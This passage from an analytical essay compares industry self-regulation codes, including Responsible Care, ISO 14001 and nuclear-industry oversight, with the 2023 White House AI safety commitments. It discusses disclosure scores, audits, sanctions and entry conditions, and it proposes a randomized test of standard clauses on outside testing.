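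The scores measure what companies have publicly disclosed about their conduct, so a zero doesn't mean a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't agreed to publish anything, and some have good reasons to keep security measures private. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security indicator, so the others could probably have said more without helping an attacker.

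A high score can also overstate what companies did. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something that worked against them. Meta earned the child-protection point by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

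The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74.4% on average, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information on risks, but one point out of 30 explains little of that gap. The members are mostly large developers with more staff to write reports, and they may have been doing more of the promised work before they signed.

The study can't separate these possibilities, because it has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed. It shows how much evidence the signatories published, but not whether signing changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report their actions within about six months.

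### Checks, sanctions and conditions for joining

The codes differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest which features matter but can't prove it.

| Code | Outside check | Sanction | Condition for joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion, apparently never used | Membership of the trade association | Pollution no better or worse; fewer accidents |
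| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audit of management systems | Expulsion | The same, plus certification | No measurable further change |
| ISO 14001 | Usually a yearly audit | Possible loss of the certificate | A working management system | Better legal compliance; less pollution |
| White House commitments of 2023 | None | None | Signature | About half the indicators publicly documented; no earlier scores |

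Some of the evidence for sanctions comes from the nuclear industry. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at US nuclear plants. The institute twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry also had few companies and little price competition, whereas the few leading AI developers compete fiercely. The nuclear evidence is a single case study without a comparison group, so it is weaker than the studies of chemical plants.

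Andrew King later similarly wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and usually have impartial checks on compliance. The Responsible Care results suggest that the checks are not enough without the pressure, or without a clear target to check against.

A code that admits only good performers can help outsiders see which companies to trust, but it may improve conduct less than an open code would. Responsible Care accepted any company in the trade association, and it attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters. Stricter entry conditions could have kept them out and preserved membership as a sign of good performance. But ISO 14001 also accepts facilities with bad records, provided they build the required system, and Potoski and Prakash estimated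 a slightly larger benefit across all facilities than among those with perfect records.

A code may be more effective if it requires companies to do some work when they join, such as publishing their latest test results and letting an auditor see how they got them, than if it requires a good record. A company with weak safeguards could still join, but it would have to do more than sign.

None of these studies measured the effect of uniform wording. Unlike non-members, Responsible Care members had accepted a common text, but they also belonged to a trade association, attended its meetings and received its advice. There was no comparison group of companies that had the same duties written in their own words. The wide range of White House scores shows that companies can sign the same text and then publish very different amounts of evidence, but it doesn't show that the text has no effect.

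A regulator could run a better test by phasing in a standard clause. It could require six of the twelve companies with safety frameworks, chosen at random, to adopt a common clause on outside testing this year, and the other six to adopt it next year. Until then, the second group would have the same duty but word it themselves. Auditors could count the outside tests each company ran and the problems it fixed before release. With twelve companies, the test would detect only a large effect, but the companies wouldn't have chosen their own group.
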